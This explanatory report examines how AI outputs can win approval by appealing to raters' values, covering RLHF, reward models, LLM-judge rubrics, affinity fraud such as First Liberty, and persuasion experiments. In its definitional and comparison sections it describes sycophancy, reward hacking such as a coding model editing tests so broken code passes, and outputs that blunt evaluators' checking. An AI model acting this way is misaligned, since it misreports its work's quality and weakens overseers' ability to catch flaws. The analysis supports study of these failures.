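# When AI outputs win approval by appealing to an evaluator's own values

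## When does an AI output exploit its evaluator's values?

Developers train and test AI models largely on approval. An evaluator, either a person or a model standing in for one, scores an output or picks the better of two, and training then makes the higher-scoring kind of output more common. A human evaluator whose judgments feed into training or testing is called a rater. Raters have moral, political and religious commitments. Value matching means presenting an output so that it fits those commitments, through its wording, examples or choice of arguments. Value matching may win approval for poor work, and if it does, training on approval can teach models to do more of it.

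In a hypothetical case, a rater compares two memos on whether a town should fund a three-year scheme of free school lunches for all 2,000 of its pupils. At $3 a meal over 180 school days, the scheme would cost $1.08 million a year. The first memo opens with the principle that no child should go hungry because of what a parent earns, returns to fairness in every paragraph, and wrongly gives $1.08 million as the three-year cost. The second memo is dry, but it gives the correct three-year cost of $3.24 million and compares the scheme with a cheaper one for poor families only. The rater cares a great deal about equal treatment of children, agrees more and more with the first memo while reading it, never does the multiplication, and rates that memo higher. A rater with opposite politics could make the same mistake over a memo about parental responsibility and taxpayers' money.

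### How ratings shape a model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it in a stage called post-training. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it starts its updates by fine-tuning the pre-trained model on a broad set of ideal responses, so that the model learns to imitate good examples (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). Developers usually introduce ratings after this step.

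The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Crowd-workers read several responses to the same prompt and label the one they prefer. Because no workforce could read everything an assistant produces during training, developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. It is trained to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones. The assistant then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

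Each comparison in this kind of data, including the choice of the first lunch memo, records which response won but not why. If many raters make similar choices, the reward model will tend to give higher scores to responses with that moral tone, and nothing in the data will show that the raters overlooked a budget error.

Ordinary users also supply ratings, judging the answers to their own questions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, noted that OpenAI had for the first time added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

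In many pipelines, a language model now scores the responses. This LLM judge receives the prompt, the response and usually a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to train a model on a judge's scores. For each prompt, the model produced a group of candidate answers, and a judge scored each one under the rubric. The training procedure subtracted the group's average score from each candidate's score and divided the result by the spread of scores within the group. It then made answers that scored above the average more likely and answers that scored below it less likely. Because each score is judged relative to the group, a bad answer can become more likely if the other candidates score worse.

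Much then depends on the rubric's wording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate" the user's views, and the social harmony rubric rewarded those that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers had deliberately searched for values likely to produce this effect, so the rubrics show that an attractive word can lead to a bad criterion, but not how often this happens in practice.

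People are still involved when judges replace raters, because somebody has to choose the judge and approve the rubric. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgments enter at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to auditing the finished system. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including that people's judgment is biased and context-sensitive, and that their values are plural and contested. Value matching involves both of these problems.

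### What an output can mirror

An AI output can mirror the view a user states in the prompt, the rater's own values, or the criteria a developer gives to an LLM judge. People often confuse these three, which differ in how much of the relevant information reaches the model during training.

When a user states a view in the prompt, the model receives it directly. Sharma and colleagues tested this by asking assistants to comment on a text, such as an argument, and adding a line in which the user claimed to like or dislike it. The assistants commented more favorably on the same text when the user claimed to like it than when the user claimed to dislike it. Users can also reveal a lot about their views without stating them, through their vocabulary or how they frame a question.

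A model normally has no information about the values of the individual rater. When a crowd-worker scores a response to somebody else's prompt, nothing in that prompt describes the crowd-worker, so the model cannot tailor its answer to that person. Instead, the reward model passes on the average leaning of the whole pool of raters. The resulting assistant may frame its answers in the raters' moral terms for everyone, including users who do not share them. A town official who asks a neutral question about school lunches could receive a memo that appeals to the values of the people who rated earlier memos.

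This separation breaks down when the rater also wrote the prompt, which this report calls author-coupled labelling. The prompt's wording then contains clues to the rater's values, and a model can learn to use them. Public datasets vary on this point, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe three. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users of an open platform. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowd-workers to choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Community Alignment gathers comparisons from annotators in five countries to study diverse values. When people vote on answers to their own questions, an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the rater, and it is impossible to tell from the votes alone which agreement mattered.

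A judge's rubric is part of the judge's instructions, which the model in training usually does not see. The model has to learn by trial which answers score well. This may be easier than with human raters, because the same criteria apply to every answer, while people disagree with one another and get tired. If a developer copies the rubric into the model's own prompt, the model no longer has to learn the criteria by trial.

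A rubric also differs from a conviction. An LLM judge that approves a wrong answer because its rubric puts harmony above correction has followed its instructions, and whoever accepted the rubric is at fault. But a judge may also have leanings from its own training that favour some moral vocabulary regardless of the rubric. Those leanings function much more like a human rater's values.

### A definition by effect on judgment

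Value exploitation is value matching that makes an evaluator more likely to approve a flawed output. A high approval rate doesn't prove value exploitation, because good work that suits its readers also wins approval. To test for it, an experimenter needs both flawed and sound answers, each in two versions, one that matches the evaluator's values and one that doesn't. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

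| | Flawed answers approved | Sound answers approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values not matched | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Values matched | 60% | 75% | 15 points |

Matching halves the gap, which measures how well raters tell sound work from flawed work. If raters see 100 flawed and 100 sound answers, without matching they approve 110, of which 40 (36%) are flawed. With matching they approve 135, of which 60 (44%) are flawed. Overall approval rises from 55% to 67.5%, so a developer who tracked only approval would record a clear improvement.

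In the same table, a model gains 30 points of approval by repairing the flaw in an answer that doesn't match the rater's values, and 15 points if the answer already matches them. Matching a flawed answer to the rater's values without repairing the flaw raises approval by 20 points.

If matching raised approval of sound answers from 70% to 85% and left approval of flawed ones at 40%, the gap would widen from 30 to 45 points. Matching would then have helped the raters, perhaps because they followed an argument better in familiar terms. If both rates rose by 10 points, the raters would be more lenient but no worse at telling sound answers from flawed ones. This would still count as value exploitation under the definition, because raters would approve more flawed answers. A developer could partly offset the leniency with a stricter threshold, but matched answers would keep an unearned advantage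 over unmatched ones when the two competed. Both the approval rate for flawed answers and the gap are therefore worth reporting.

Calling an output flawed requires a standard that does not depend on the evaluator's approval. One workable standard is that a defect counts as a flaw if the evaluator would hold it against the answer on learning of it. The rater in the lunch case wants children fed and would want the town to budget for it properly, so the wrong total is a flaw by the rater's own standards. This test also separates a lapse from a deliberate trade-off, in which a rater notices the wrong total but still prefers the first memo because they think the principle matters more.

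### Sycophancy, persuasion, reward hacking and deception

Sycophancy is the most closely related concept. Sharma and colleagues use the word for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues narrow it to inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a user's claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction or resistance. That kind of agreement requires a user who has put something forward, whereas the lunch memo requires only a rater with convictions. Sycophancy can also occur with no moral values in play, as when a model accepts a user's mistake about the capital of Australia.

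Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode gives a broader description, in which sycophantic models tailor responses "to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" without making the responses better. Value exploitation would fit that description, though "quirk" is an odd word for a moral commitment. Raters are entitled to their convictions, which do damage here only when raters rely on them instead of checking the output.

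Ordinary persuasion aims to move people towards a conclusion about the subject. An evaluator's job is to judge the work, and an output can influence that judgement without changing the evaluator's view of the subject. The rater in the lunch case already favoured free lunches, so the memo didn't change the rater's opinion of the policy. Instead, it led the rater to judge the memo as better than it was. Persuasion can also succeed without impairing the audience's critical judgement.

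Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well on a measure without doing what its developers wanted the measure to track. In a standard example, a coding model edits the tests so that its broken program passes, which doesn't involve anyone's values. Value exploitation is a form of reward hacking when a model has learned it from approval scores. A human speechwriter can also exploit an evaluator's values, even though no reward model is involved.

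Value exploitation requires no intent, unlike deception in the usual sense, which requires an attempt to make somebody believe something false. Some of the many candidate answers that a model generates in training will happen to contain moral language that raters like. If those answers score a little higher, training makes that language more frequent. The model doesn't need to represent the rater or plan around the rater's weaknesses. A model that did plan in this way would also fall under the definition, because the evaluator's judgment suffers in the same way, but developers would have reason to treat it as a more serious fault.

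### When is it right to adapt to someone's values?

Value matching is arguably a merit. A dietitian who advises a patient during Ramadan plans the meals around the fast. A teacher in a farming district explains percentages with crop yields. Advice that ignored such things for the sake of neutrality would be worse. It would not be neutral either, since a memo about costs and benefits suits readers who already think in those terms.

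Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, supports this view. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the usual description of the alignment problem doesn't specify whose values are the target. Work on pluralistic alignment responds by trying to represent diverse values or mediate between them instead of averaging them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) explains that people's judgments may form several clusters with incompatible foundations, which a single moderate answer conceals. On this view, a model that gives everyone the same carefully moderate reply has failed to take some of them seriously.

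OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised document's five headings include faithfulness to human intent and support for human agency. According to a Japanese comparison of the old and new versions, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the text adds that these five do not limit the range of human values the model should respect.

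The revised Spec also limits adaptation. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants and substitutes its judgment for theirs. The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to consequences they had overlooked. It may raise those considerations, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made.

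日本時事新聞 describes an example from the Spec in which a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. Placing the order without comment would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would take it too far. The Spec instead approves of asking whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. The model thus adapts to the user's values openly and leaves the decision to them. This case is easy, though, because the user has stated both wishes outright. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and give little help with difficult cases, which seems fair here. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

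Whether a user asked for a perspective doesn't determine whether it impairs their judgment. A user who asks for a socialist or libertarian analysis can still overlook a false statistic because they find the analysis agreeable. And an assistant that adopts a user's moral vocabulary without being asked may not impair anyone's judgment. The Spec's rule on inferred preferences covers how a model should behave towards a user, while value exploitation concerns the effect on an evaluator's ability to find faults.

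The harder objection is that value questions often have no answer that can be shown to be correct. If nobody can establish which answer about assisted dying, for example, is flawed, nobody can fill in the table of approval rates, and "exploitation" risks becoming a pejorative for answers that please people whose opinions the critic rejects. This objection is partly right. When two answers differ only in which ultimate value they put first, the definition does not apply, so it cannot show that an evaluator who prefers the one that matches their own values has made a mistake.

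Most outputs that people evaluate are not like that. An essay on assisted dying will report what a law permits, how many patients used it and what opponents argue, and readers on both sides would count an error in any of these as a defect. *Justice After Identity* treats preferences as evidence about alignment, not as its final standard, partly because misinformation can distort them and framing can shift them. If a rater's preference between two memos flips when only the moral vocabulary changes, it is weak evidence about the content.

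*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, goes much further. It holds that even coherent, locally legitimate preferences often drive social dysfunction, and it proposes a non-negotiable floor that would rule out a vast array of preferences people actually have. The idea of value exploitation doesn't need such a floor, because the only test is whether evaluators still catch the faults they would want to catch.

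Ideas about manipulation partly explain what is wrong here. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ruled out using its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines are unchanged in the 2026 version. One philosophical account holds that manipulation influences people by bypassing their capacity to weigh reasons, which fits the lunch memo fairly well. Another account treats hidden influence as the defining feature of manipulation. The memo fits this account poorly, because the appeal to fairness is in plain view and the rater may know that they welcome it. However, the rater does not notice how the appeal affects their own checking. Whether that counts as manipulation is debatable, but an experimenter can measure the effect without settling the question.

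### Hard cases

Suppose a Muslim user asks how to buy a house without paying interest, which the user's faith forbids. A good answer works within that faith, perhaps by describing an arrangement in which a bank buys the house and resells it to the user at a higher fixed price, payable in instalments. Because the religious commitment is part of the question, recommending an ordinary mortgage would not answer it. But an answer that respects the commitment could still get the total cost wrong, or present one school's ruling as the agreed position of all scholars. The user would object to either mistake on noticing it. Devout phrasing would exploit the user's faith if it made the user less likely to notice such mistakes; otherwise it would be ordinary courtesy.

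Bhattacharjee and colleagues label claims that rest on faith or values separately, and say a model should engage with them respectfully, without validating or challenging them. This rule is sensible when a user asserts a doctrine, but it gives less guidance when the user takes the doctrine as given and wants practical help. Any useful answer then has to proceed on the user's premise, though it can do so without vouching for that premise.

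This line is difficult to measure in real conversations. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026 and used an automatic classifier to pick out those in which people sought personal guidance. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that 9% of the guidance conversations included sycophantic behaviour, compared with 38% of those about spirituality. The spirituality category includes astrology and tarot, where ThePrint reports that Claude sometimes played the fortune teller and went along with the predictions users hoped for. The classifier's criteria included willingness to push back and praise in proportion to merit. An answer that respectfully stayed within a user's religion could seem too unwilling to push back even if it misled no one. The 38% is good evidence of agreeable behaviour in conversations about spirituality, but it does not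 measure how often users accepted a flawed answer because it suited their beliefs.

Fitting the audience's values is part of the task when writing a sermon or a campaign speech, so a rater who scores a sermon higher for speaking to the congregation's beliefs is judging it correctly. The definition applies only when the rater overlooks some other fault, such as a misquoted line of scripture, because the message is welcome.

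The last case is a sound argument reworded to appeal to its reader's values. Suppose a charity wants public money for job training in prisons and has solid evidence that the training reduces reoffending and saves more than it costs. Its first draft argues from compassion and second chances, and a conservative reader rejects it. An assistant then rewrites the draft around public safety, the discipline of work and careful use of taxes, without changing any figures, and the same reader approves it. Psychologists call this moral reframing, arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. This is not value exploitation, because the argument has no flaw for the reader to miss, and the reader may well have judged it more fairly without the unfamiliar vocabulary.

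That verdict applies to this one text, not to the assistant's skill at rewriting, which would work as well on a bad argument. To assess the skill, an experimenter could put a false savings figure into both drafts and compare how often conservative readers caught it in each. Readers can also assess an appeal to thrift as an argument, but a rewrite that begins "as fellow conservatives" encourages them to trust the speaker because of a group membership that a model doesn't have. People who commit affinity fraud often use the same tactic, targeting a group whose identity or beliefs they share or pretend to share.

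## How does affinity fraud work, and how far does the comparison with AI go?

The *Investor Bulletin* on affinity fraud from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the usual pattern. A promoter either offers a fake investment or offers a real one and lies about its risks, its track record or the promoter's own background. Many of these frauds are Ponzi schemes, in which the promoter pays earlier investors with money from later ones and passes the payments off as profit.

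### From membership to silence

The promoter starts by targeting a group. Many promoters belong to the group, and others pretend to. The SEC's running list, *Affinity Fraud Cases* (2023), includes schemes aimed at Hmong-Americans, Tongan Americans, Orthodox Jews in Los Angeles, Navy veterans and police officers.

The promoter then wins over leaders whom the group respects, and they recommend the investment to others. According to the SEC, these leaders may not know it is a scam and may lose their own money. Their recommendations can therefore be sincere, and a listener can't easily tell them from those of someone who has examined the accounts.

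In affinity fraud, investors trust the seller instead of checking the offer. *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) uses the sociologist Lynne Zucker's distinction between trust based on institutions, on a person's past dealings, and on shared characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. A newcomer with no record and no regulator behind him can still draw on a shared religion from the first day. Investors who lack reliable information about an offer may rely on that shared faith instead, even though it is no evidence about the assets.

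Trusting one's own group can be reasonable, since members often know each other's history and a cheat risks losing his standing. But frauds have more reason than honest sellers to advertise their membership. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 sellers are frauds, and that all the frauds but only half of the honest sellers present themselves as fellow believers. An investor who buys only from fellow believers chooses among 495 honest sellers and 10 frauds, so the risk of picking a fraud doubles from 1% to about 2%. Because about 98 of every 100 such sellers are still honest, investors will rarely learn from experience to drop the habit.

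Early payouts strengthen the trust by reassuring people who have already invested and giving them a success to describe to friends. *Republican elite in Georgia still roiled by collapse of $140 million Ponzi* (Amy, 2026) reports that Noula Zaharis, a securities regulator in Georgia, called such frauds "schemes that pay". The only check every investor can make is whether the money arrives on time, and a Ponzi scheme passes it until new money runs short.

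When payments stop, victims often try to resolve the problem within the group instead of going to the authorities. The SEC finds this especially common when respected leaders recruited the investors. Dearden, Jasperson and Miller, in *Mechanisms of Affinity Fraud Victimization*, cite a 2017 prosecution in which the promoter had confessed and pleaded guilty to a fraud with estimated losses of more than $12 million. The prosecutor said some investors still believed the promoter would one day build a trading platform and repay everyone.

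### First Liberty Building & Loan

First Liberty was a lender in Newnan, Georgia, founded by Brant Frost IV, who had spent decades in conservative politics. The SEC's *Edwin Brant Frost IV and First Liberty Building & Loan LLC* (2025), a notice of its lawsuit, outlines the case. From about 2014 to June 2025, the company sold investors shares in its loans and promissory notes, which are written promises to repay borrowed money with interest. It offered returns of up to 18%. Frost told investors that their money would fund short-term loans to businesses, which would repay them by refinancing elsewhere. Some of the money went into such loans, but most of them defaulted. From at least 2021, Frost paid existing investors with new investors' money.

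He presented First Liberty as a Christian, politically conservative lender. AJC (2025), the website of the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, reports that talk shows carried the pitch, inviting listeners with at least $25,000 to join a "patriot economy". The radio host Erick Erickson, whose show First Liberty sponsored, told his audience that he had known the Frosts for years and that they were good people. One couple invested $450,000 after hearing him vouch for the family. Another host, John Fredericks, said he had vetted the company thoroughly. He cited the family's ties to the Republican Party, its years of advertising on larger conservative platforms and the firm's presence in Georgia since 1993. These assurances did not show whether borrowers were repaying their loans.

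Recruitment also happened in private. The Georgia Secretary of State (2026) found that a financial adviser had recommended the notes to his clients, many of them seniors, and taken commissions outside his firm.

A later AJC (2025) article describes the lack of checks on First Liberty. For more than a decade, the company failed to register its notes with the state. Registration would have forced it to disclose its finances. The SEC alleged that Frost told some investors that only one loan had ever defaulted, when as many as 90% may have been in default. In late 2024, a financial adviser whose client was interested in First Liberty became suspicious of the promised rates and asked Georgia's banking department whether the company had a license. Georgia doesn't license commercial lenders, so the department suggested he try the Secretary of State's office. That office says it first heard of First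 Liberty when the company closed, and other state agencies knew of no complaints either. Loyalty may explain some of this silence, but some investors were still receiving payments in June 2025 and had no reason to complain.

First Liberty closed on June 27, 2025. The SEC sued on July 10, alleging a fraud of at least $140 million involving about 300 investors. *First Liberty founder Brant Frost IV sentenced to 15 years in prison* (Sicurella and Yamanouchi, 2026) reports that Frost pleaded guilty to wire fraud in May 2026 and admitted under oath that he had knowingly taken part in the scheme. He was sentenced on October 26 and ordered to repay more than $76 million. The Department of Justice's *Newnan Businessman Sentenced for over $76 Million Ponzi Scheme* (2026) uses that lower figure for investors' losses, presumably because investors had already received some of their money back as supposed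 interest and principal.

Alabama's state auditor and a company run by a former chairman of the Georgia Republican Party both lost money. Amy also describes a 77-year-old retired business owner who lost $750,000. He had been spending the income on Christian missions and was about to invest more when First Liberty collapsed. At the end of 2025, the receiver a court had appointed to recover money for investors held $3.59 million in assets.

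### What researchers have measured

Dearden and colleagues tested whether religious people are more drawn to sellers of this kind. In spring 2020, 1,030 members of an online panel, chosen to resemble the US population, completed a survey on which of two men they would rather invest with. Andrew goes to the respondent's church, where he is well respected and other members are investing with him. He needs the money quickly, gives no educational background and estimates returns of 50% to 300% a year. Jim is a stockbroker with a finance degree whom the respondent doesn't know, and he expects returns of about 6% a year. Andrew received 36.2% of the choices.

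More religious respondents chose Andrew more often. Each extra point on a religiosity scale that spanned 21 points multiplied the odds of choosing him by 1.04. Under the fitted model, about 30% of the least religious respondents and 49% of the most religious would choose him if they were otherwise average. Belief in a just world, the idea that people get what they deserve, made no measurable difference.

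None of the tests of trust reached statistical significance, although the abstract also reports that trust was associated with choosing Andrew "to a lesser extent". The survey measured trust with a single question about people in general, which would miss someone who trusts fellow churchgoers but hardly anyone else.

A bigger weakness is that Andrew differs from Jim in his promised returns and credentials as well as his church. Respondents who chose Andrew may have wanted the 300% return he promised. To isolate affinity, the researchers would have needed a second version of Andrew who made the same promises but had no connection to the respondent. The choice was also hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their actual savings.

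Deason and colleagues studied 376 schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The median scheme took in $14.7 million from 150 investors and lasted 3.1 years. SEC documents mentioned elderly victims in 17% of cases, family or friends in 10.6%, a shared religion in 10.4% and a shared ethnicity in 7.2%. The researchers report that 46.2% of schemes had an affinity link or elderly victims. However, that figure is the sum of these four shares and another 1% for clients of a legitimate business, and 9.8% of schemes fell into more than one category. The total therefore seems to count some schemes twice, and the true share is probably no higher than about 36%.

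Schemes with more affinity links lasted longer, even when the regression controlled for marketing methods, the perpetrator's criminal record and several other factors. The abstract suggests that affinity also went with more money raised and a larger cut for the perpetrator, but the regressions do not support either claim. Schemes that paid for recruitment, through commissions or referral rewards, did raise more money, about 60% more according to the fitted coefficient. Affinity's link to duration but not to money raised fits the idea that group members are slow to suspect or report a fraud better than the idea that affinity makes them hand over larger sums. However, the regression for money raised explained under 2% of the variation, so it could have missed a real effect of affinity.

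Comparisons between states are hard to interpret. Utah, where many residents share a religion, had more schemes per person than anywhere except Washington, DC. But in the main regression across all states, those with a higher proportion of religious adherents had fewer schemes.

The 376 schemes are only those the SEC detected, so the sample will miss many successful affinity frauds if loyal victims keep quiet. SEC lawyers also choose which facts to put in their filings. No one has counted the honest dealings within the same groups. If a tenth of honest private investments are also made between people of the same religion, a 10.4% share among frauds would mean the religious tie added almost no risk.

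A third line of research looks at the aftermath of fraud. Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, exposed in December 2008, cost investors many billions of dollars and hit Jewish families and charities especially hard. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) used a court list of more than 10,000 victims to compare places with many victims and places with few, before and after the news. In places with many victims, people moved money from investment advisers into banks. The paper estimates the extra withdrawals at $363 billion, and the direct victims' own losses can explain less than 5% of that. Withdrawals were concentrated in areas with large Jewish populations, and the paper found no sign of a reversal up to four years later.

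The financial crisis was happening at the same time, but the result held when the researchers controlled for local house prices and compared areas of similar wealth, age and religious composition. It suggests that distrust spreads through a group much as trust does, and that it harms advisers who did nothing wrong. Advisers who also offered financial planning, and so had closer relationships with their clients, lost less. Many people apparently still relied on personal relationships, even after a fraud that had exploited such relationships. The study does not show whether Madoff's investors checked him less carefully because he belonged to their group.

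### Protections that ignore the seller's character

The SEC advises investors to research both the promoter and the investment, however trustworthy the person who brings the offer seems. A search for past convictions helps only a little, because just 17% of the main perpetrators in Deason and colleagues' sample had a previous conviction for financial fraud.

Checking registration means asking a regulator whether the seller and the investment are on file. First Liberty's notes would have failed this check, but Madoff's firm would have passed because it was registered with the SEC. The SEC did not act on repeated warnings about him.

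Independent custody would have been a stronger safeguard. A separate bank or brokerage holds the assets and reports the balance directly to the investor, so the promoter can't spend the money or invent the figures. Madoff's firm kept custody itself. An outside audit adds another check. An accountant compares the promoter's books with bank records and, if the business is a lender, asks borrowers what they owe and have paid. The investor also has to confirm that the auditor is genuine, because the SEC alleged falsely audited statements in 13% of the schemes.

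None of these checks requires an investor to judge the seller's character. A custodian reports the same balance whether the promoter is devout or only pretending. This matters because an investor can judge character correctly and still lose everything. *Feds seek 14 years for First Liberty leader as supporters urge leniency* (Yamanouchi, 2026) quotes Frost's lawyers as saying that the business ran legally for many years until he panicked over missed payments. Prosecutors replied that he chose deception and self-enrichment. On either account, Frost's long history in conservative politics was real, but investors could not have learned about the defaults from it.

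Such checks take time and money, so people rely on trust instead, which is usually enough for a small loan between neighbours. Some ways of collecting ratings apply the same principle to AI outputs.

### Where the comparison holds

An AI model can signal similarity with less effort than Frost could. His standing rested on decades of party work and about $1.4 million in political donations from him, his relatives and their businesses. A model has no standing in the group to lose, and it needs only one sentence to open a memo on school lunches with the rater's favorite principle. It can do so just as easily when the memo's budget is wrong as when it is correct.

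The other likely similarity is reduced checking, although it takes experiments to show whether people judge value-matched messages less carefully. Investors have no duty to check but can lose their savings if they don't, whereas raters have the job of checking but lose nothing when they miss an error. Raters also tend to work separately, with no trusted radio host to vouch for an answer. However, the reward model extends their approval to answers that no rater has seen.

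The comparison with affinity fraud fits human raters and users better than it fits an LLM judge that is only following its rubric, because the judge's approval doesn't depend on trust in a fellow group member.

### Where it breaks down

Early payouts have only a loose counterpart in AI. A user who gets twenty correct answers from an assistant may not check the twenty-first, but those twenty answers were correct, whereas a Ponzi payout is false evidence of profit. A Ponzi scheme must also collapse once new money no longer covers the promised payments, and then everyone learns of the loss. A budget error that a rater overlooks may never be discovered, because the rater goes on to the next comparison without knowing there is anything to report. In this respect, the AI problem could last longer than a fraud.

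Frost's conviction depended on intent, which value exploitation does not require. Prosecutors hoped that a long sentence would deter other fraudsters, but punishment cannot deter a training process. Investigators who looked only for concealment or a motive could also miss the fault in an AI's output. Checking the product works in both cases, because it can expose a false total whether a person or a training process produced it.

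Fraudsters usually know their victims. The SEC describes a Florida promoter who pitched investors over meals in expensive restaurants and found clients through their friends and relatives. A promoter like him can learn what each guest cares about and avoid inviting a skeptical accountant. A model in training usually doesn't know what its individual raters care about and can't choose them. First Liberty's radio advertising is a closer parallel to training because it gave one message to an audience with known leanings. An assistant that picks up a user's politics from the prompt is more like the promoter.

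The two pitches also develop differently. A promoter devises an appeal and tries it on the people within reach. Training strengthens whatever earned approval across many raters, so a phrase that pleases some and annoys as many others gains little. An appeal is more likely to survive if the raters lean the same way or if hardly anyone objects, as with a line about caring for children. Accuracy also earns approval when raters check for it, so training can teach a model to do sums correctly, whereas a Ponzi promoter has no sound product to improve. But checking a sum takes more effort than noticing an appeal to fairness, as in the school lunch case.

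## Do people judge less carefully when a message matches their values?

Experiments on messages that match people's values measure whether people change their opinion on the issue, trust the source more, or notice fewer flaws in the message. Only missed flaws, such as the wrong total in the school lunch case, count as value exploitation.

Researchers can measure opinions and trust by asking people about them, but they have to plant flaws in a message to measure whether people miss them. They rarely do this in experiments on persuasion.

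### Moral reframing

In experiments published in 2015, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested whether political arguments work better when framed in the audience's moral terms than in the speaker's. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. Other experiments dealt with health care, military spending and making English the official language of the United States.

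People seldom appeal to the other side's values unprompted. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh's *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) reports that participants rarely did so even when Feinberg and Willer offered a cash prize for persuasive arguments. The paper also describes work by Voelkel and Willer (2019), who found that conservatives and moderates gave more support to a progressive economic platform when it appealed to patriotism, family and tradition.

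These experiments measured changes in support but did not measure whether people caught errors. A conservative who had never thought of same-sex marriage in terms of loyalty may have learned a new reason to support it, and may have examined that reason carefully.

Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh looked for a similar effect outside the laboratory. They studied discussions from 2013 to 2015 on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. They had a language model label which of 19 basic values each comment endorsed or opposed, then measured how far apart the poster and the commenter were on the values both mentioned.

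Distance in the opening exchange did not predict a delta, but each extra standard deviation of distance over the whole conversation went with about 32% lower odds of one. Posters were also slightly more likely to reward commenters who expressed similar values in other threads. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh interpret the growing similarity as reframing that emerges in conversation. However, their final measure includes everything the poster wrote, so posters who adopted a commenter's terms after being persuaded would produce the same pattern. Successful discussions were also longer, averaging 3.8 comments against 2.6, and the analysis does not control for length. Deltas also don't measure whether the winning argument was sound.

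### Personalized messages from AI

A language model can tailor a message to each reader at almost no cost, and several experiments have tested whether this makes the message more persuasive. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an early test with 8,587 people in the United States. GPT-4 wrote each reader a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. It tailored some messages using one to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party, which were true for some readers and false for others. Another group received a generic message written without any such facts.

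Compared with people who read nothing, readers of correctly targeted messages moved 4.83 points towards the message's position and readers of generic messages moved 6.20 points, a difference that chance could explain. Wrongly targeted messages moved readers by only 3.12 points, significantly less than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have lacked information about what particular groups believe, or that its training on human ratings may have reduced each group to its most common opinion. Its messages could then have sounded stereotyped. Hackenburg and Margetts did not conclude that personalization fails, and in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they stressed that they expected later experiments to find that it has an advantage.

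Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to have found one. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2% higher odds of ending closer to their opponent's position than those who debated a human without them. The paper also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the facts than without them (P = 0.04).

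Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that last claim because of a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The estimated advantage in odds over plain GPT-4 is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal information out-argued people, but it does not establish that the information made the difference.

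*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. Its three studies included 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, most of whom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. In the first study, the personalized models received the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. Later studies also gave them nine more facts about the participant, including ideology and party. Personalization raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and by no more than one point under any method. An average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personalization added about a twentieth.

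| Experiment | Participants | What the personalized AI knew | Gain over the AI without that information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | One to nine personal facts | −1.37 points (not significant) |
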